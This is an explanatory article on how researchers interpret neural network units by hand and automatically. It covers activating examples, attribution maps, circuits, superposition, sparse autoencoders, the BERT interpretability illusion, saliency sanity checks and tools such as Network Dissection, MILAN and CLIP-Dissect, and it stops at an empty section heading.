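# Automated and manual interpretation of neural networks

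## How people explain neural networks by hand

Interpreting a neural network means explaining in words what its parts do, or why it gave a particular output. In manual interpretation, a person collects data from inside the network, looks for a pattern and writes down what they see. In automated interpretation, software does some of those steps, often using a second neural network. The automated methods closely follow the manual ones, and many of the automated methods' weaknesses are easier to see in the manual version.

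A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs a single number, its activation. Many networks replace negative totals with zero, so the activation is max(0, w·x + b) for inputs x, weights w and constant b. A neuron responds strongly, or "fires", when its activation is high. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the previous layer's output. The first layer of an image classifier takes in pixels. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its neurons has an activation at every token.

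Training sets a network's weights through many small adjustments, and nobody decides what a given neuron will respond to. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations produce the behaviour they see. The network under study is called the subject model, and any single part of it that someone tries to explain is called a unit.

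An explanation of what part of a network does, such as what a neuron responds to, should hold for every input, so researchers observe that part over many inputs. An explanation of a single decision, such as why the network called a photograph a clock, may apply to no other input. To find it, researchers take that one input and work out which of its pixels (or words, if the input is text) or which units inside the network caused the output.

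### Labelling a unit

The usual procedure for a unit goes like this:

1. Run a large collection of inputs through the subject model and record the unit's activation on each.
2. Keep the inputs with the highest activations. These are the unit's activating examples.
3. Look for what they share.
4. Write it down in a phrase or a sentence. This label is the explanation.
5. Sometimes, test the label on new inputs.

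In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) explained neurons by hand in a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text, so "I love dogs" gives three inputs: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, graduate students read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them, since three matches among randomly drawn sentences would be unlikely. The students also marked which prefixes contained each pattern.

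The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 on text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 on text about television shows. But they found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so a typical label listed several patterns. Between 20 and 35 percent of the examples fit no pattern.

Geva and colleagues also measured how deleting a token changed a neuron's activation. For each of 1,600 neurons, they took the 50 examples that activated it most strongly and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. The last token mattered more than the first, though less so in the upper layers. This agrees with the students' labels, which mostly described surface wording in the lower layers and topics in the upper layers.

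### Two labels for the same ten examples

Testing matters because different labels can fit the same examples. Suppose the ten examples that most strongly activate a neuron in a text model include "took the 7:40 bus to work", "the tram was full of office staff on their way in" and "cycles to the bank where she is a teller", and the other seven are similar. One reader labels the neuron "ground transport" and another labels it "commuting". Both labels fit all ten examples, so choosing between them requires new inputs that fit one label but not the other.

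| New input | Activation if the label is "ground transport" | Activation if the label is "commuting" |
|---|---|---|
| The freight train hauled grain across the plain. | high | low |
| He takes the ferry to the office every morning. | low | high |
| She drives to work. | high | high |
| The soup needs salt. | low | low |

Only the train and ferry examples help decide between the two readers' labels. If the neuron fires on both, the right label may be wider, such as "travel". If it fires on neither, the label may have to be "commuting by land", which is narrower than either reader thought. The reader can also use the deletion test by striking out "to work" in the bus sentence and checking whether the activation drops.

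In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks. It might have been detecting clocks, or just the curves in them.

Cammarata sampled images from across the full range of activations and, without seeing the activations, sorted over 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But after hundreds of images, he began to see after-images and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were really there.

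The team then drew its own stimuli. Plain arcs pushed the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles excited the neuron less, but its activation increased as the corner grew rounder. The drawings contained no clocks, so these results rule out the label "clocks", but they are consistent with "curves of a certain orientation". When the team weighted each image by its activation, however, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55 percent of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images.

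*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence for a label that says what a neuron detects. Researchers can test the neuron on photographs and drawings, or have a computer adjust an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible (feature visualization). They can rotate an image and check that the neuron stops firing as another, tuned to the new angle, starts. They can also check which weights feed the neuron, which later neurons use it, and whether weights set by hand reproduce its behaviour. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that all seven together could still miss a rare second stimulus that activates the neuron.

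### Reading an attribution map

An attribution map is a heat map of how much each part of one input contributed to one output. A person picks the input and the output, computes the contributions, colours the input accordingly, and describes what the hot regions have in common.

A single neuron's total, before the network replaces negative values with zero, is the sum of its inputs multiplied by their weights. If three inputs of 3, 1 and 4 have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, they contribute 6, −1 and 2 to a total of 7, so the first input contributes the most. Over many layers the relation is no longer a plain sum, and methods differ in how they divide the output among the inputs.

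A heat map shows which parts of an image contribute to a neuron's response, but the reader has to judge what the neuron detects there. Heat along the rim of a clock could mean that it detects curves, metal edges or round objects. To reduce this ambiguity for 3b:379, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied activations by weights, as above, and then generated a picture of what the contributing neurons in the layer below responded to. The pictures showed curves. They also revealed faint curves in some photographs that Cammarata had wrongly sorted as having none.

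### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. To trace one by hand, a researcher labels units in neighbouring layers and reads the weights between them. The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Olah and colleagues give the example of a car detector in InceptionV1. Window detectors excite it from the top of its field of view and wheel detectors from the bottom. Their longer dog-head circuit spans four layers. One chain of neurons responds to heads that face left and a mirrored chain to heads that face right. The chains inhibit each other at every step, and at the end some neurons take input from both and respond to a dog's head facing either way. A looser detector that fires on any jumble of snout, eyes and fur could also have worked, so the researchers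 learned something from the weights that the activating examples would not have shown.

A claim about a circuit can be tested by editing a weight, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changes. But the method depends on the units' labels, so it fails where a unit has no single label.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Another neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that feature visualization produces for it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which shows that it isn't responding to a quality that cats and cars share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make circuits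 especially hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The labelling procedure can miss the problem. If a neuron fires hardest on one kind of input and more weakly on three others, its top ten examples look uniform. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations and show their other meanings only at lower ones. The ground-transport neuron above could be one of these, and neither reader could tell from its top examples.

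The usual account of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. If we treat the activations of a layer with n neurons as a point in n-dimensional space, each property corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but exponentially many can be almost at right angles. If each property takes one of these directions, every neuron helps represent many properties. The properties then interfere with one another, because the presence of one makes others look faintly present. This interference stays low as long as each property is rare, since rare properties seldom occur together.

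In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to compress a list of artificial properties into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five properties, two dimensions and every property usually present, the network kept the two most important properties and dropped the rest. When the properties were rare, it stored more than two, as directions at angles to one another. Networks without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero never stored more properties than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result applies to real networks.

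A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that properties can be at right angles to one another without lining up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common kinds of text each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model gets that kind right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) see ample evidence for superposition in general in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, while Cammarata now argues in *Neural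 Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the founding examples.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If properties correspond to mixtures of neurons, then the mixtures are better things to label than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for them. Researchers train it to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

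x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f(x) is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of f, which drives most of them to zero on any given input. Each item of the dictionary is a feature, and f(x) is its activation. (Elhage and colleagues also use "feature" for the underlying property itself.)

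Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which its activation is high. Nobody would have found this feature by examining individual neurons, because the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

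For a more general comparison, a member of the team scored 162 features and neurons blind, using examples from all levels of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12 out of 14. The gap is wide, though it comes from one rater and a small sample.

Someone still has to collect the examples that activate each feature and write a label for it, just as for a neuron. In this case there were eight times as many features as neurons.

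### Three jobs for a machine

Explaining a unit by hand involves gathering evidence, writing an explanation and grading it. This takes a person minutes to hours per unit, and two people may label the same unit differently, so researchers have tried to automate all three steps.

Computers have long done part of the gathering, as when Geva and colleagues used one to search the training text, but a person still had to decide to draw an arc or think of a ferry. The explainer is the person or model that writes the explanation. The scorer sees only the explanation and uses it to predict how the unit will behave. The closer the predictions are to the true activations, the better the explanation's grade. In manual work the explainer often grades their own label, which is a good reason to hide the activations, as Cammarata did.

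A page on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues units of language models, shows why the grading matters. It labels one unit of the model Gemma-2-2B "recursive", an explanation written by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The page draws on 16,384 stretches of text but lists no examples that activate the unit. It does list tokens that the unit makes less likely, including "recursion", "recursive" and "recursively". A visitor cannot tell whether the label describes what the unit responds to or what it suppresses.

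## Why manual explanations do not scale and why readers disagree

A careful person could work out whether "recursive" describes what the Gemma unit responds to or what it suppresses, but nobody has time to do this for every unit. Careful people also get labels wrong. Readers usually see an unrepresentative part of the evidence, and researchers have no agreed test of when a label is right.

### The cost of reading every unit

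Suppose a person needs five minutes to read a unit's activating examples and write a label, and works 1,800 hours a year. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Labelling them all would take 307,200 × 5 ÷ 60 = 25,600 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. The same assumption gives these totals for other networks:

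| What the person labels | Units | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of neurons in a small language model | 512 | 43 | 0.02 |
| A large dictionary of features for that layer | 131,072 | 10,900 | 6 |
| All neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 25,600 | 14 |
| A dictionary of ten million features | 10,000,000 | 833,000 | 460 |

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a small model's single layer of 512 neurons. A person could label the neurons in about a week, but labeling the largest dictionary would take six years. Each new dictionary also has new features to label, and the team published the features of 90 dictionaries.

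Five minutes is a low estimate, because it leaves no time for testing. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand to check one label for one curve detector. At five seconds an image, that takes more than an hour. Spending an hour on each neuron in GPT-2 XL would take about 170 person-years. Measuring disagreement requires a second reader, which would double the total.

Explaining single decisions requires a new heat map or circuit for every input, so the number of explanations grows with the number of inputs. A person can take hours to read one circuit.

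Researchers therefore examine only small samples of neurons. In the study by Geva and colleagues, students labelled 160 of 65,536 neurons, about 0.24%.

### Selective evidence

A person who labels a unit usually sees only the inputs that activate it most, drawn from one collection. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. BERT, a language model from Google, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The team treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most strongly.

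Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Each dataset suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels were unrelated.

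To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions), or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or picked at random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
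|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top ten | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| A random direction's top ten | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a random direction, so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten examples is poor evidence that the unit means anything. Across the study's four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

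Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the effect to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so if we treat the lists as points in space, sentences on one topic form a clump. The points farthest in any given direction often belong to the same clump, so a reader who looks at those sentences will see a shared topic. The clump changes with the dataset because the datasets lie in different regions of the space. A simple classifier could identify the source dataset of most sentences from the numbers alone.

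Unusual sentences made the samples even less varied. The one percent of Quora questions farthest from the others made up 48 percent of the neurons' top-ten examples. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant ten percent of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

Some neurons did track something more general. The team split each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs in the novels, but for only 1.9 percent in all four datasets. That is still far above chance, which would produce 1.7 percent in a single dataset and almost none in all four. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but a reader is unlikely to find them by looking at ten sentences.

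The illusion may be weaker for some kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. These neurons should behave more consistently across contexts, and their top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a mixed collection of text datasets. According to the paper, the illusion could still return for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

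A varied dataset doesn't help if the reader looks only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that produce lower activations are often very different, and the top examples don't reliably predict them. Rare meanings are also easy to miss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that represents Colorado and, rarely, tornadoes.

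Researchers also choose which units to publish. *Zoom In* included a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now writes that he never saw another and knows of no other published example that fits the pattern. He also thinks he and Olah misread the first one. A single striking circuit, if interpreted correctly, can show that a phenomenon occurs but not how common it is.

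### Two readings of one neuron

Readers can look at the same images and see different things, so more evidence would not settle every disagreement. A clear example is 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in 2020 as a mixture of unrelated things.

In October 2026 Cammarata changed his mind about a neuron. The blogger thezvi quotes his account in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He decided that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

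The new label covers images that the old one would not have predicted. Cammarata reports that the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. It fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times. But the old label was partly right. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

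Whether 4e:55 has one meaning or two depends partly on what counts as a meaning. Researchers could narrow the question by drawing a plain V, as the *Curve Detectors* team drew plain arcs, and comparing the neuron's response with its response to a cat's face of the same outline. If the responses matched, "V shape" would be an adequate label. If the neuron responded much more strongly to the cat's face, the label would have to mention cats. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference matters. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and says that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic.

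A reader's knowledge also limits which patterns they can find. In an account reported by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. A reader who stopped before the translation would have called the neuron polysemantic.

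The opposite mistake is just as easy, because someone determined to find one theme in a set of images usually can, just as annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions. The V-shape label has better support than those patterns because it extends to pool tables and excludes snail shells, which no one could have learned by looking harder at the original grid.

### Scoring units by eye

Disagreements like this would matter less if researchers had an objective measure of whether a unit is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that indicated whether a sparse autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied partly on one team member's ratings from 0 to 14, in which the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. He rated blind and saw examples from all levels of activation, so the gap is reasonable evidence that he found the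 features easier to read.

The score of 0 is harder to interpret on its own, because it means that the rater could not form any hypothesis, which depends on the rater as well as the neuron. A rater who missed the V in 4e:55 or could not read Bengali might give 0 to a neuron that has a short, accurate description. Cammarata now cites the score as an example of how the field underestimated neurons, and thinks most neurons in modern language models are readable.

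A study with only one rater cannot show how much a second would have agreed. The BERT study suggests that the difference could be large. Its six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction. Some of that gap may exist because they did not all read the same directions, but Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that the annotators imagined some of the patterns.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

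Readers of heat maps face a similar problem, but researchers found a test that does not depend on visual judgment. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared its heat maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heat map that reflects that learning should change.

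A heat map that stays the same whatever the model's weights are cannot explain what the weights do. For example, if a model's output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, is (w₁, w₂). A heat map that uses this gradient therefore changes when the weights change.

The team applied the test to Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They randomised it in stages from the output layer down to the input and drew new maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, at each stage. They compared several methods:

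- Plain gradients changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image.
- Guided Backpropagation works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change, even after the team had randomised every layer. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies its values by GradCAM's, failed in the same way.
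- Integrated Gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, gave mixed results. The numbers changed, but a person could still see the bird after the team had randomised several layers.

The small model also explains why the bird remains visible after the top layers are randomised. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the map (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, x₂ = 0 and its place on the map is blank for any value of w₂. A bright pixel will usually show up, whatever its weight. The bird's outline therefore comes from the photograph, but a reader may take it as a sign that the network relied on the bird. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the decision, but this is hard to see on a map that shows only the size of each contribution.

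In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The team also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

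*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its own image classifier changed a great deal when its weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot support that conclusion. Failing it is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a method that turned the weights into meaningless static would also pass.

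### Which faults automation can remove

Automation can remove most of the manual work. Software can collect examples for every unit, and a language model can write the labels. Reducing the work also makes it practical to run tests that people skip. If the software explains every unit, or a random sample of them, researchers no longer have to generalise from the cases they happened to notice.

Automation removes selective evidence only if someone designs it to. A program can easily draw examples from several datasets and from all levels of activation. But if it gives a language model the ten Quora questions that most activate neuron 221, the model will probably write something about songs, as a person would. That label might even score well on more Quora questions. The controls from the manual studies remain useful, because a method that finds equally convincing labels for neurons and for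 random directions has a problem, whether a person or a machine writes the labels.

Reliance on human judgement is the hardest problem to remove. An automated scorer can measure how well a label predicts activations, so people don't have to judge whether the label sounds right. This would help with disputes like the one over 4e:55, since "V shape" and "cats and cars" lead to different predictions about how it responds to a pool table. But people still choose the test inputs and decide how good a prediction has to be.

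Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher might say each neuron has a single meaning with related offshoots, while another might count several meanings. Software will apply either rule consistently, but it cannot show which rule is right.

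### The case for manual work

People studying networks by hand came up with most of the hypotheses that automated methods now test. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues described curve detectors, polysemantic neurons and circuits after a long study of one image model. Bolukbasi's team discovered the BERT illusion because they could not confirm their first labels on a second dataset.

Experts can also realize that they have been asking the wrong question. When Cammarata reexamined neuron 4e:55, he stopped listing the objects in the images and looked for something they shared. He now sometimes asks how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. According to thezvi, Cammarata later found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and as far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

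Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, since the software is called John the Ripper, but the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged only by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A better language model might not have helped, because the description left out the neuron's effect on the output.

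Expert attention is also unreliable. Head Topics reports that Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he saw the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. By then the cat-and-car reading was six years old, and other researchers had built on it. These cases show how people help choose hypotheses and tests, but only a direct comparison could show whether people write better labels than machines for the same units.

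## Matching units in image models to named concepts

The first software to label units automatically worked on image models. At the time, these were usually convolutional networks, which apply each unit's weights to every patch of an image. Each unit therefore produces a grid of activations, called an activation map. If the activations are high wherever there is a dog and low everywhere else, "dog" is a reasonable label. If people have marked where the dogs are, a program can check the label by comparing the map with those marks.

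### Measuring overlap with a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged five collections of annotated images into one dataset, Broden. Its labels cover more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, though scenes and textures apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Their method labels a unit as follows:

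1. Run every Broden image through the subject model and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the unit's active region.
4. Compare the active region with the pixels labelled for each concept, across all images.
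5. Choose the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels that are active and have the label) ÷ (pixels that are active, have the label, or both)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a unit's active region contains 1,000 pixels in total:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels also active | Pixels in either | IoU |
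|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3,000 | 600 | 3,400 | 0.18 |
| brown | 20,000 | 900 | 20,100 | 0.045 |
| tree | 1,500 | 20 | 2,480 | 0.008 |

"Brown" covers more of the active region than "dog" does, but most brown pixels lie outside that region, so "dog" scores higher. Many concepts cannot score anywhere near 1, so the cut-off of 0.04 is not as low as it looks. For example, the active region covers about 0.5 percent of the dataset, so a concept that covers 5 percent can score at most 0.1.

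Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so this method also needs to be tested on random directions. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those units that carried exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts that the method detected fell by 80 percent. The method counted a mixture only if it matched the outline of a concept already on the list. This is good evidence that AlexNet's individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

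The team also showed online workers 15 highlighted image patches per unit and asked whether the label described most of them. They counted only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. Broden's colour and texture labels described only a minority of the first layer's units well, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it detects something Broden does not include. In other cases, the automatic and human labels described the same pattern differently. For one unit in the fourth of the five convolutional layers, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines".

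### Combining concepts

Combining concepts lets the same list describe more units. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the unit in the table never fires on black dogs, and 1,200 of the 3,000 dog pixels are black. "Dog AND NOT black" then covers 1,800 pixels, still includes 600 active pixels, and scores 600 ÷ 2,200 = 0.27 instead of 0.18.

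There are too many formulas to test them all, so a beam search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps only the ten best formulas at each step. Beam search can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an exact search instead.

Across 512 units of a network that classifies scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one unit, the closest single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields in general.

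Some of the increase is automatic, because a higher limit on length also allows every shorter formula. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 units themselves. They judged 69 percent to be meaningful combinations, while the other 31 percent of units fired for at least some unrelated concepts. This step needed a person, since a formula can list examples of an idea without naming it. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails, a feature Broden has no label for.

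### Writing labels in free text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the list altogether. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most activate a unit, marks the active region in each, and searches for the description d with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The second term penalises phrases that fit almost anything. If λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once someone has seen the regions. At that setting, however, the second term also penalises words like "the" and produces clumsy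 sentences, so the team set λ to 0.2.

Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals. People would describe its regions as "animals" with probability 0.2 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.1, so an ordinary captioning model would output "animals". But people use "animals" for one unit in ten and the longer phrase for one in a thousand. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.2, "animals" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" scores −0.92, so MILAN outputs the more specific description.

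To estimate the two probabilities, the team trained an image captioner and a small language model on 60,000 human-written descriptions of 20,000 units. They then compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones on networks not used in training. For one classifier, ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35 on a measure of text similarity, against 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for the logical formulas. The comparison favours MILAN because it was trained on the same kind of human descriptions, and because formulas made of ANDs and ORs were unlikely to resemble sentences. MILAN also made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes or using vague phrases like "similar color patterns".

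### Doing without labelled pixels

All of these methods require a lot of human annotation. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and the lists for an image and a text are similar when the text fits the image.

CLIP-Dissect labels units using a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image, and records each unit's activation on the same images. It then labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations.

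The result depends heavily on how the program measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one known class. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare lists of numbers, found the right class name for only 10 percent of neurons on average across four sets of images, because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A measure similar to MILAN's, based on each neuron's top 100 images, averaged 77 percent. It reached 95 percent with images from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the classifier.

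CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, in under four minutes, while MILAN took 56 minutes and Network Dissection took over four hours. CLIP-Dissect's candidate words do not have to come from the images used to probe the units, so it could name things that those images did not show. Using a collection of images without dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons.

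Units in hidden layers have no known correct labels to check against, so online workers rated how well each label matched its unit's top ten images. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, but words picked at random averaged 2.61, so a middling rating is weak evidence that a label is right. The labels fitted the strongest activations best. For many units, images from the top 1 or 5 percent of activations were only loosely related to the label.

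CLIP-Dissect averages each activation map into one number, so it loses the location information that Network Dissection relies on. It gave the label "zebra" to a unit that was probably detecting stripes, and it missed that another unit responded to white backgrounds.

### When nothing on the list fits

CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "music", although neither people nor MILAN could find a clear meaning for it. A program that picks the best match from a list will always return one, even if every option is bad. The usual remedy is a minimum score, like Network Dissection's 0.04. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off that left between 22 and 30 percent of units in two networks unlabelled. Two evaluators gave labels above the cut-off an average of 0.75 out of 1, and labels below it 0.53. But a unit can fall below the cut-off because it has no simple meaning or because its meaning is missing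 from the list, and the score does not show which.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) treat the unlabelled units as worth investigating. SemanticLens takes the images that activate a unit, crops them to the relevant part, converts the crops to vectors with a model like CLIP and averages the vectors. The average is a point in the same space as words and images, so a user can search for units by typing text. Searching a ResNet-50 classifier for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the classifier used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums.

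To label units with SemanticLens, the user supplies a list of concepts. A unit stays unlabelled if no concept matches it better than an empty text does. The team examined unlabelled units that mattered for recognising oxen and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The classifier ranked "ox" among its top five answers for more than half of these pictures. A person still had to inspect the unlabelled units, but SemanticLens greatly reduced their number.

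### Testing labels on generated images

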